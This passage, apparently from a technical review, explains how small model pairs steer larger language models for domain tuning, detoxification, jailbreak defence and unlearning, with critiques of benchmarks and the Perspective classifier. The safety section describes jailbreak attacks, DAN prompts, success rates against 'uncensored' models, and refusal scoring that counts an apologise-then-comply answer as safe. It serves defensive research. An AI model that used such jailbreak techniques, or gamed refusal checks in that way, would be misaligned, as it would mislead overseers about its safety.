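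If the interface returns the top tokens at every position and can continue a partial answer, the program can save most of these calls. It lets the large model write a long stretch, computes the steered choice at each position, keeps the text before the first token that steering would change, and makes a new call from there. If steering changes 14% to 25% of the tokens, as in the proxy-tuning experiments, a 300-token answer would take roughly 40 to 75 calls instead of 300.

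Training can also require many calls to the large model. Consistent Proxy Tuning, which trains the expert inside the steering sum, needs the large model's logits for every training example, and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, has 392,702 of them. A method that Xie and colleagues published in late 2025 avoids most of these calls by fitting a Gaussian process to the large model's logits for a small sample of examples, then using it in place of the large model.

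For each possible answer, the predicted logit of a new example x is

ẑ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ s

Here s lists the recorded logits, k(x) measures how similar x is to each recorded example, K measures the similarity between every pair of recorded examples, σ² allows for noise, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded logits, in which the examples most similar to x usually count most.

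With Llama 2 13B as the large model, the method needed calls for 1.38% of the training examples, chosen to differ from one another. Choosing examples at random required five times as many calls (6.9%) and gave slightly lower accuracy. On a dataset with 364,000 examples, choosing the sample and fitting the Gaussian process stand-in took about half an hour, while tuning the expert took 16 hours on six graphics cards. A larger sample doesn't always help, since fitting often failed numerically with 10,000 examples.

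On these same tasks, the tuned 7B model alone was nearly as accurate, but Xie and colleagues also report two tests in which steering helped more. When they cut the training sets to between 100 and 12,000 examples, the tuned 7B model averaged 66.6%, plain proxy-tuning 72.5% and the new method with the stand-in 72.9%. Almost all of that gain came from adding the large model's predictions. On six harder datasets with full training sets, the gain came from the new training method instead. The 7B model alone scored 70.0%, plain proxy-tuning 69.3% and the new method 73.5%.

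They also tried a real commercial interface, that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, which returned the top five tokens. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, with prompts worded so that "yes" and "no" almost always appeared among the five. Training took 31 calls for 2,490 examples. The experts were Qwen3 models of four sizes:

| Expert | Expert alone | Qwen-Plus steered by it |
|---|---|---|
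| 1.7B | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| 4B | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| 8B | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| 14B | 92.4% | 93.5% |

Qwen-Plus alone scored 90.9%, or 91.6% with ten worked examples in its prompt. The test had 275 questions, so the best result had only seven more correct answers than Qwen-Plus alone and three more than the 14B expert alone. A developer who already has that expert gains little from paying for Qwen-Plus as well. The payments also continue after training, because the method saves calls to Qwen-Plus only during training and still needs one for every later question.

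### One word split two ways

When the vocabularies differ, the small models may have no score for some of the large model's tokens. Suppose the large model has " lovely" as a single token, with its leading space, while the small models split it into " love" and "ly". After "The room was", the small models have no score for " lovely", only a shift for " love" that covers "lovely", "loved" and all other words that begin the same way.

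A program could match tokens by spelling and add this shift to the large model's entry for " love". That would leave " lovely" unchanged and promote a different word. If the program then picked " love", the large model would have to continue with "ly" to form " lovely". That pair of tokens almost never appears in its training data, because its tokenizer always encodes " lovely" as one token.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's predictions suffer when text is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way, in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. After "Hello", the small model OLMo 2 1B gives the token " world" a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, about 60 times lower, even though the prompt already contains part of the word.

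The simplest solution is to choose two small models that share the large model's vocabulary, usually from the same family. Companies often publish their tokenizers even when they keep the weights private, so a developer can check for a match. Some researchers have instead mapped the tokens of one vocabulary to similar ones in another, or used only the tokens that both contain. Hayase and colleagues point out that these methods can distort the models' predictions.

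### Steering one byte at a time

Their own method converts every model's predictions into a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. If each model predicts the next byte instead of the next token, all three models' predictions cover the same 256 values, and the formula applies unchanged.

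To get byte predictions from an ordinary model, the program does the following:

1. It lists the token sequences that cover the text so far. Only the last token may run past the end of the text.
2. It removes every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce, such as " wor" followed by "ld".
3. It uses the model to calculate the probability of each remaining sequence.
4. It groups the sequences by the first byte after the end of the text, adds up the probabilities in each group and divides by the total.
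5. After doing this for the large model, the expert and the anti-expert, it combines the three byte distributions with the steering formula and picks a byte.
6. It adds the byte to the text, updates the three lists and starts again.

Suppose the text so far is "The room was lo", and the large model's only candidates are " lovely" at 0.30, " low" at 0.12 and " loud" at 0.18. Their total is 0.6, so the next letter is "v" with probability 0.5, "w" with 0.2 and "u" with 0.3. The small models may split these words differently, but they also end up with a probability for each letter. With invented numbers for them, the formula gives:

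| Next letter | v | w | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Scoring every sequence that covers a passage of 100 characters would take about 10³⁰ tokens of computation. Removing the impossible sequences avoids nearly all of this computation. The method works with byte-pair encoding, a common kind of tokenizer that builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. With such a tokenizer, a sequence is possible exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is possible, which is quick to check. The remaining sequences all split the text in the same way, apart from the last few bytes. On average, Hayase and colleagues needed less than one extra token of computation for each passage.

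The conversion barely reduces quality. OLMo 2 1B predicted English text at 0.87 bits per character with this method and 0.85 with its ordinary tokens. Generation is slower, though, because the model now runs once per byte. Llama 3.1 8B alone took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes this way, compared with 2.85 seconds normally.

Normalising at every byte also makes steering more approximate than the token-by-token formula already is. Choosing the first letter of a word limits the program to words that begin with that letter, and the shift for that letter blends the effects on all of them.

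The method works with Llama 3 and 4, Qwen 1 to 3, several DeepSeek models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, but not with Llama 2, Gemma or Kimi K2. It also needs an interface to return more probabilities than ordinary steering does. When the text ends at a space, tens of thousands of tokens can come next, and the program has to add up all their probabilities. A list of the top 20 gives only part of each sum. Byte-level steering therefore allows a freer choice of small pair for open models but helps little with closed ones.

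Hayase and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B Instruct as the expert and the untuned OLMo 2 1B as the anti-expert. They tested the steered model on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests).

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Expert alone | Llama 3.1 8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
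| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The arithmetic result is the most impressive. The prompt's five worked examples already showed the untuned Llama the answer format, yet the steered model still beat both of its components by more than 20 points. The MMLU prompt had no examples. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the untuned Llama's 27.8% probably reflects format errors more than missing knowledge, and part of the gain comes from fixing those errors. On AlpacaEval 2 the steered model only matched the 1B expert, although Hayase and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the expert. They did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't show how much of the gain from direct tuning can be recovered with a pair of models from another family.

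## Checking toxicity and sentiment against fine-tuning

In 2021, steering GPT-2 Large with a pair of small models reduced its toxicity and changed the sentiment of its text more effectively than tuning it directly. But the direct tuning method was fairly weak, and a stronger one outperformed steering a year later.

### The test

Liu and colleagues took their toxicity prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a beginning and an ending. They randomly chose 10,000 beginnings that Perspective API had scored as non-toxic, since a user who types a harmless prompt doesn't expect abuse in return. Each system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. Besides average maximum toxicity and perplexity, they reported the chance of a toxic continuation, defined as the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations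 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. They also measured variety as the number of distinct words, word pairs and three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

Both toxicity measures describe the worst case. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%.

Liu and colleagues also collected human judgments on 120 of the prompts. They paired the steered model's continuations with those from four alternatives, making 960 pairs. Three crowd workers judged which text in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt.

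### Toxicity in 2021

The directly tuned baseline was GPT-2 Large, further pretrained on nontoxic text. Liu and colleagues scored OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with Perspective and kept the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents with 63 million tokens.

| System | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
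| GPT-2 Large, untuned | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further pretraining | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Steering, large pair | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Steering lowered average maximum toxicity by about twice as much as further pretraining did, with almost the same perplexity and equally varied output. The non-toxic expert alone did worse than further pretraining, although it was also trained on clean text. This may be partly because the expert learned from online comments, which resemble the prompts less than web pages do.

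In each comparison, the crowd workers rated the steered text as less toxic more often than the alternative. The margin over untuned GPT-2 was only 10%, and the workers found the two models' text equally fluent. The margin looks small next to the automatic scores because the workers saw randomly chosen continuations, and most of what GPT-2 writes after a harmless prompt is harmless too.

### Sentiment against the prompt

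For sentiment, Liu and colleagues had untuned GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations of each web prompt, then sorted the prompts by how a sentiment classifier labeled the continuations. A prompt was negative if all 25 continuations were negative, positive if at least 24 were positive, and neutral if 12 or 13 were positive. The harder task is to continue a negative prompt positively or a positive one negatively. For further pretraining, they used the most positive or most negative 2% of OpenWebText.

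| System | Neutral prompts continued positively | Negative prompts continued positively | Positive prompts continued negatively | Perplexity when steering towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untuned | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 29.3 |
| Further pretraining | 77.2% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 30.5 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 60.4% | 58.4 |
| Film-review expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 64.3 |
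| Steering, large pair | 94.5% | 36.4% | 64.0% | 45.8 |

Further pretraining helped with neutral prompts but rarely produced text with the opposite sentiment to the prompt. Steering did so much more often, but its text was clearly less fluent. The positive expert alone did better than steering on negative prompts, though its text drifts towards films. The negative expert alone did worse on positive prompts, succeeding 38% of the time compared with 64% for steering.

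In that direction, the crowd workers preferred the steered text's sentiment in 62% to 78% of comparisons with each alternative except GeDi. GeDi came close on sentiment, but the workers rated its text much less fluent and less relevant.

### Why clean text was not enough

Liu and colleagues say this pattern occurs because training methods can steer a model only towards wanted text, not away from unwanted text. Fine-tuning on clean text never shows the model what to avoid. It makes an insult less likely only by making the words found in clean text more likely.

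Steering with a toxic anti-expert can make insults rarer than they are in clean training text, while further pretraining on that text can at best match it. In an invented example, GPT-2 gives an insult a probability of 1% in some context, and clean web text uses it there 0.4% of the time. Further pretraining, if it works perfectly, lowers the probability to 0.4%. Now suppose a non-toxic expert gives the insult 0.5% and a toxic anti-expert gives it 5%, a ratio of 0.1. At the strength of 2 that Liu and colleagues used, steering multiplies the insult's probability by 0.1², or 0.01, which brings it to about 0.01%.

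The same reasoning applies to sentiment. Cheerful web pages probably contain few passages that begin with a complaint and then turn positive, so a model trained on them gets few examples of how to continue a negative prompt positively.

This explains why steering beat further pretraining, but it doesn't show that steering beats fine-tuning in general. A developer can also train a model on scores for the text it generates, so that it learns what to avoid as well as what to write.

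### Reinforcement learning overtakes steering

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, tuned GPT-2 Large in this way and tested it on the same 10,000 prompts. Their method works in a loop:

1. The model writes continuations for 85,000 training prompts.
2. Perspective scores them, and the program sorts all continuations collected so far into five equal groups by toxicity. Each group has its own special token.
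3. The model trains on all five groups, with the group's token added to the prompt. A penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the token of the least toxic group, and the loop starts again.

In use, the program always adds the token for the least toxic group. The model also learns from toxic text, but as examples of text that belongs to a different token. For sentiment, a sentiment classifier replaces Perspective.

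Lu and colleagues also tried PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models at the time. They tested toxicity on the web prompts and on prompts for short stories, which were not part of the training.

| System | Toxicity, web prompts | Toxicity, story prompts | Negative prompts continued positively | Positive prompts continued negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untuned | 0.527 | 0.572 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
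| Further pretraining | 0.428 | 0.442 | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| Steering, large pair | 0.314 | 0.343 | 36.4% | 64.0% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.234 | 43.1% | 67.8% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.193 | 46.6% | 72.5% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning beat steering on every measure. Steering achieved 64% of Quark's reduction in toxicity on the web prompts, and 78% and 88% of Quark's gain on the two sentiment tests. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 3.5% with Quark and 12.8% with steering.

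Quark's lead in toxicity is probably real but smaller than these scores suggest, because Perspective's scores were used both to train Quark and to measure toxicity. The small pair was instead trained on comments that people had labelled. When crowd workers compared the two methods on web prompts, they chose Quark's text as less toxic in 14% of cases and the steered text in 10%. On story prompts, the figures were 16% and 7%. Quark and further pretraining tied at 12% each on web prompts, even though Quark's toxicity score was less than half as high. Random pairs rarely contain a toxic text, so this test is not sensitive enough to show a difference in rare failures, but it also gives little independent support for a large one. For sentiment, which workers could compare in every pair, their preference for Quark over steering was clearer, at 32% to 18% when the aim was positive text and 37% to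 29% when it was negative.

The scores were also collected at different times. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but copied the web-prompt scores for steering and further pretraining from the 2021 paper, and Jigsaw had been retraining Perspective in the meantime. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the outputs of UDDIA, another detoxification method, within months of its publication, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. A change of that size would account for most of the gap between steering and Quark on the web prompts, but it is unlikely to explain the even larger gap on the story prompts. Liu and colleagues had not used the story prompts, so Lu and colleagues presumably scored all the systems on them at about the same time.

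The perplexities in the two papers aren't comparable either. Untuned GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25.5 in Liu and colleagues' toxicity test and 11.3 in Lu and colleagues', so comparing Quark's 12.5 directly with steering's 32.4 is misleading. Relative to untuned GPT-2 in the same paper, Quark raised perplexity by 10% and steering by 27%.

### The training signal or the weights?

Unlike DExperts, Quark updates the large model's own weights and learns from scores for that model's own text. Two further results suggest that the second difference matters a good deal.

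In one variant, Lu and colleagues left out the special tokens and trained GPT-2 only on the least toxic group of its own continuations. Average maximum toxicity on their validation prompts was 0.263, compared with 0.194 for the full method. This model never saw text marked as bad, yet it was far less toxic than the model that Liu and colleagues had pretrained further on clean web pages. That baseline's poor result therefore can't be due only to having nothing to subtract. Repeatedly training a model on the best fifth of its own output can keep improving it, because that fifth gets better as the model does.

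Training on the toxic examples also helped keep the model from becoming repetitive. When Lu and colleagues kept the tokens and trained only on the least toxic group, toxicity fell to 0.115, but the number of distinct word pairs relative to length dropped from 0.79 to 0.43.

The other result comes from *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (2023), which steers a frozen large model with a second model, the adapter, trained for this with reinforcement learning. With Quark as the training algorithm, the steered GPT-2 Large reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.138, below the 0.196 of the directly tuned model. The adapter was also a GPT-2 Large, so this saved no computation, and the two scores come from different years, with the same risk of drift. But on GPT-3, a distilled GPT-2 about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 worked about as well as a larger adapter. For a developer who has a reliable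 way to score text, training the small model on those scores is a promising alternative to tuning it on a fixed collection of text.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 Large dates from 2019, and recent work has not properly repeated the comparison between a small pair and direct tuning on current models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) replicated DExperts with the original expert and anti-expert, but on GPT-2 Small and without a directly tuned model for comparison. With one continuation generated per prompt, 4.2% of the untuned model's continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, while none of the steered ones did.

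This is less impressive than it sounds. In the 2021 test, 12.8% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If the tries are independent, the rate is about 0.5% per continuation, and a sample of 200 would contain no toxic text about a third of the time.

Surana and colleagues also used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minorities without slurs or swearing. Of the steered continuations, 98.5% scored below 0.5. They describe the drop from 100% as brittleness, but the drop is small, and the ToxiGen continuations were also longer (30 tokens instead of 20). More seriously, Perspective may not recognise prejudice in this polite form at all.

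An and colleagues used DExperts as a baseline on untuned Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o as the judge. In their toxicity test, they requested either toxic or non-toxic text, so the test measures control in both directions, not the reduction of accidental toxicity. DExperts produced the requested class 76.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for their own method, a fixed table of token scores. DExperts was better at producing toxic text when requested, with a recall of 58.3% against 38.5%. On reading level, it matched the requested level, out of three, no more often than chance. DExperts can still control toxicity on newer models, but these results don't show how it compares with direct tuning.

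Later papers use altered versions of the original protocol. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B as well as GPT-2 Large. Their method reduces toxicity by adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt until a classifier's score for the output falls below 0.5. They generated three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling nearly deterministic. The highest score among three such continuations is a much less strict measure than the highest among 25 at full temperature, so their figures are not comparable with those from 2021. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on cleaned text, keeps the 25 continuations for measuring variety but computes perplexity with Llama 2 7B instead of GPT-2 XL. It also reports the tuned model's accuracy on ordinary tasks,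 which is a useful check.

### Problems with the classifier

All the automatic toxicity scores from 2021 and 2022 come from Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that it was never fit for its central role in research.

The best-known fault of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier is that its scores depend on who is speaking or mentioned. Jigsaw's own early tests showed that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses hatred that depends on background knowledge. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A model can therefore score better by avoiding mention of minorities, and a real reduction in politely worded prejudice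 may not change its score.

A steered model may score as less toxic partly because it avoids certain groups or dialects. A developer can test for this with harmless prompts that name different groups and with ordinary text in a minority dialect. If the steered model mentions the groups much less often than the untuned model does, or gives the dialect text much lower probabilities, some of the improvement comes from avoidance. People who belong to the groups or speak the dialect should judge a sample of the texts.

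Perspective's scores are also hard to interpret when toxicity is rare. Saglam and Kalogerias justify the threshold of 0.5 by its 88% agreement with human raters. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. If a share b of a model's continuations is really toxic, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a text with score s is toxic is

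b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)(1 − s))

With b at 3%, this is 3% for a score of 0.5 and 22% for a score of 0.9. The calculation assumes that the classifier errs on model output in the same way as on Jigsaw's texts, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, it shows that many flagged texts may be false alarms, and taking the highest of 25 scores makes them more likely to be counted. To correct for this, raters can check a random sample of flagged texts from each system and estimate how many are really toxic. The raters should also see the prompt, because the protocol scores each continuation without it, and a phrase that is harmless alone may be violent in context.

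Scores change a lot between versions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were corrections, such as a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang that went from 0.87 to 0.01. When they rescored the DExperts paper's outputs, most systems kept their relative positions, but further pretraining looked somewhat less toxic compared with the others, so the 2021 comparison was slightly unfair to direct tuning. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping every generated text, scoring all systems with the same version at the same time, and recording the date. Liu and colleagues published their continuations, so developers can rescore them alongside new ones.

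Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Anyone who still has access and wants to compare new outputs with old Perspective scores has to score the new outputs before the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These can serve as a fixed reference but can't be used to score new text.

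None of the replacements for Perspective is fully satisfactory. Detoxify is an open classifier whose weights a developer can download and keep, so its scores won't drift. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses it to test Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. But Detoxify's training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions, as did the comments Liu and colleagues used to tune their two small models, so it is a poor independent judge of DExperts. It also counts swearing as toxic whatever the intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a definition of harmful content in their prompt, so developers who use them have to publish the prompt along with the model version.

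Developers should evaluate with a classifier that had no part in the training. Hartmann and colleagues name DExperts as an example of circular evaluation, in which Perspective supplies the training labels and then scores the output. That description fits Quark better. In the DExperts paper, Perspective selected training text only for the further-pretrained baseline, which still did worse than DExperts, and people labelled the comments used to train the two small models. For a fair comparison between steering and reinforcement learning, a second classifier should score both, and raters should read the worst-scoring of the 25 continuations from each system as well as a random sample. The worst-scoring ones reveal rare failures that random pairs miss, and the random sample is useful because the classifier may have overlooked some toxic text.

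## Using small models for safety and unlearning in chat models

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts still get past the refusals. Chat models can also repeat private or copyrighted text from their training data. A pair of small models can make a chat model more likely to refuse, or less likely to produce particular material. The second use is a form of unlearning, which means removing the influence of some training data without retraining the model from scratch.

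### A safety signal from two small models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chat model answer a request it would normally refuse. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends against jailbreaks by pairing a small chat model with a copy tuned for safety. It sets the steering strength at each token based on how much the two small models disagree, whereas an operator must choose the weights in Mitchell and colleagues' blend of helpful and harmless experts.

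The method concentrates on the start of the answer because refusals depend heavily on the first few words. When Wang and colleagues forced Qwen2 7B to begin its answers with "I'm", jailbreak prompts succeeded 19% of the time instead of 85%. They also found that safety tuning raised the probability of openings such as "I'm sorry" even when the tuned model went on to answer unsafely. The difference between the small models can therefore be useful even when the small expert would fail alone.

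They tuned the expert on only 54 examples: 36 harmful requests with refusals written by a larger model, and 18 ordinary questions with the small model's own answers. The ordinary questions keep the two small models close together on harmless requests. The strength at token t is

αₜ = 10 · (1 − exp(−10dₜ)) · exp(−0.05(t − 1))

Here dₜ measures the disagreement between the two small models. It is the sum of the differences between their probabilities for a list of words typical of refusing or agreeing, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "sure". Words to which both models give very low probability are left out.

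Suppose the expert gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.1 at the first token, while the untuned small model gives them 0.2 and 0.5. Then dₜ is 0.8 and the strength is almost 10. The shift multiplies the odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" by 15¹⁰, or almost 600 billion, so the large model's own probabilities hardly matter. If the differences add up to only 0.01, the strength is about 1. Because dₜ uses differences in probability rather than ratios, the strength doesn't rise when both small models are nearly guessing. This partly meets the objection in *CoGate* that a contrast hides how confident the expert is.

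The last factor weakens the steering by almost two thirds over the first 20 tokens. Once the strength falls below one millionth, the program turns the steering off for the rest of the answer. The steering could therefore miss an answer that starts out harmless and becomes harmful later.

### Safety gains and their price

Wang and colleagues used a 1.5B pair for Qwen2 and a 1B pair for Llama 3. Three of the four large models were "uncensored" versions, whose safety training other developers had removed. The first three columns of results show the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak. The last two cover DAN ("do anything now"), a collection of prompts that users shared online.

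| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | DAN, no defence | DAN, SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen2 72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% | 97% | 44% |

A 1B pair can thus make a 70B model refuse far more often, though the DAN results are much weaker. The scoring also favours the method. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the first 32 tokens of the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The shift promotes many of the same phrases, so a model that apologised and then complied would count as safe. The scoring also penalises some rival defences by counting harmless answers as successful attacks. Rewording requests before passing them to standard Qwen2 72B Instruct raised the measured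 success rate from 9% to 31%, partly because the model gave harmless but confused answers without a refusal phrase. Human raters, or a classifier that reads complete answers, would give a more reliable result.

The loss of helpfulness depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the other two tests are multiple-choice.

| Large model | Helpfulness | MMLU (exam questions) | TruthfulQA |
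|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 4.38 → 4.27 | 64.0 → 64.3 | 57.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.65 → 4.58 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 77.2 → 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.37 → 4.07 | 64.3 → 63.6 | 51.9 → 43.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.69 → 4.30 | 81.1 → 79.6 | 66.2 → 54.4 |

Wang and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for Qwen2 but not for a Llama model that lost 12 points on TruthfulQA. None of these tests is designed to measure how often the steered model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a process in Linux.

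Wang and colleagues did not compare steering with plain safety tuning of the large model. The nearest comparison is SafeDecoding, which tunes the large model for safety and then contrasts it with its untuned version. It tied with SecDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B and did worse on the other models. But Wang and colleagues say they did little to optimise SafeDecoding's settings, and it cut the 8B model's helpfulness score to 2.29, so the tuning may have gone badly. With only 54 training examples, computation is hardly a reason to avoid tuning the large model, though memory may be.

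Without drafting, steering slowed Qwen2 72B from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second and Llama 3.3 70B from 7.2 to 2.3. Speculative decoding, with the expert as the drafter, raised the steered speeds to 5.6 and 7.2. The unsteered models ran without drafting, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one for emulated fine-tuning. The timings also come from jailbreak prompts, where a drafter trained to refuse should do unusually well.

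A Llama 3 1B pair also protected Qwen2 models, and each attack succeeded at most 14% of the time. Pairs from another family can backfire when the models tend to word refusals differently, since promoting one wording can make the large model's usual wording less likely. Wang and colleagues report equally good results for GPT-3.5, using its five most likely tokens. However, four of the five rows in the table of GPT-3.5 results, including the no-defence row, exactly match the Qwen2 7B figures. This is probably a copying error, so the claim about GPT-3.5 needs retesting.

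### Unlearning by subtraction

The obvious way to make a model forget a text is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on that text. The usual error for a token with probability p is −log p, which rises without limit as p falls, from 4.6 at p = 0.01 to 13.8 at p = 0.000001. Training can therefore keep raising the error long after the model has stopped reproducing the text, and this can damage the model. Developers also train on other text to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, but a few hundred examples can't cover all of it.

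*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how unlearning by gradient ascent can go wrong, using the example of a model that has to forget Isaac Newton, who was born on Christmas Day. After ten passes of gradient ascent, with a penalty meant to protect other knowledge, the model repeated "Christmas" over and over, even when asked about Aristotle, who was in the protected text, and Geoffrey Hinton, who was not.

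Their alternative is to train a small model to remember the unwanted material and subtract its logits from the large model's:

z − αz⁻

The small model, called the assistant, also learns to give every token the same probability on all other text, so subtracting its logits there doesn't change the large model's predictions. This is equivalent to the DExperts formula with the assistant as the anti-expert and an expert that always gives every token the same probability.

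Suppose the text so far is "Isaac Newton was a famous", with only three possible next words. At the strength of 0.75 that Ji and colleagues used in their main test, invented probabilities give:

| | physicist | painter | farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After subtraction | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For Aristotle, the assistant should give each word a third, and the large model's prediction would stay as it was.

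Reversing the task removes both causes of damage. The assistant's error on the unwanted material can't fall below zero, so its training has a natural stopping point. The assistant also doesn't have to preserve the large model's knowledge, because the large model's weights never change.

Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers plus its output layer, and trained only a LoRA adapter on top. The assistant therefore has the same vocabulary as the large model, and running it adds about a quarter to the operations per token, but the developer needs access to the large model's weights to build it.

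### How much the large model forgets and keeps

Most tests use TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The developer first tunes a model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget some. The ideal is a model that never saw the forgotten authors, so researchers also train one on the remaining authors alone. Forget quality is a p-value from a statistical test that compares the two models' preferences between right and wrong answers. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. Model utility combines nine measures of what the model should still know, according to the review *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026).

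Ji and colleagues got these results with Llama 2 7B Chat when there were 20 authors to forget. The last column shows how much the model's answers about the other authors overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Answers about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 1.0 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
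| Gradient ascent | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with protective training | 0.29 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| Subtracting the assistant | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is similar to gradient ascent but gentler, and treats the original answer as a rejected one. Subtraction removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved much more of the rest, although the last column shows some loss. For every method, Ji and colleagues reported the training pass with the best forget quality, which may make the direct methods look more destructive than if training had stopped earlier.

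Each training pass took less than a third as long for the assistant as for NPO. LoRA made direct unlearning faster but less effective, and the assistant was still faster to train. However, using the assistant adds an extra model run for every token generated, and with only 400 questions to forget, training is short either way.

The method depends on carefully prepared training data. Ji and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the questions and answers for the assistant to remember, and write false answers for it to treat as other text. With neither addition, forget quality fell to 10⁻⁷ and utility to 0.53. The same additions made direct unlearning worse.

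They also tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on passages from the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget this copyrighted text. Subtraction reduced the overlap between its output and the real continuations to about the level before tuning. Average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed at 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for the best direct method.

### Which part of the method prevents the damage

A pair of small models alone doesn't prevent this damage. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B model to forget while adding its outputs to those of Llama 2 13B Chat, much as Consistent Proxy Tuning trains an expert. They used the standard unlearning objectives and adjusted the learning rate until each method's model had forgotten roughly as much as a model trained without data on the ten authors. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers.

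| Objective and method | Authors to forget | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the ten authors | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
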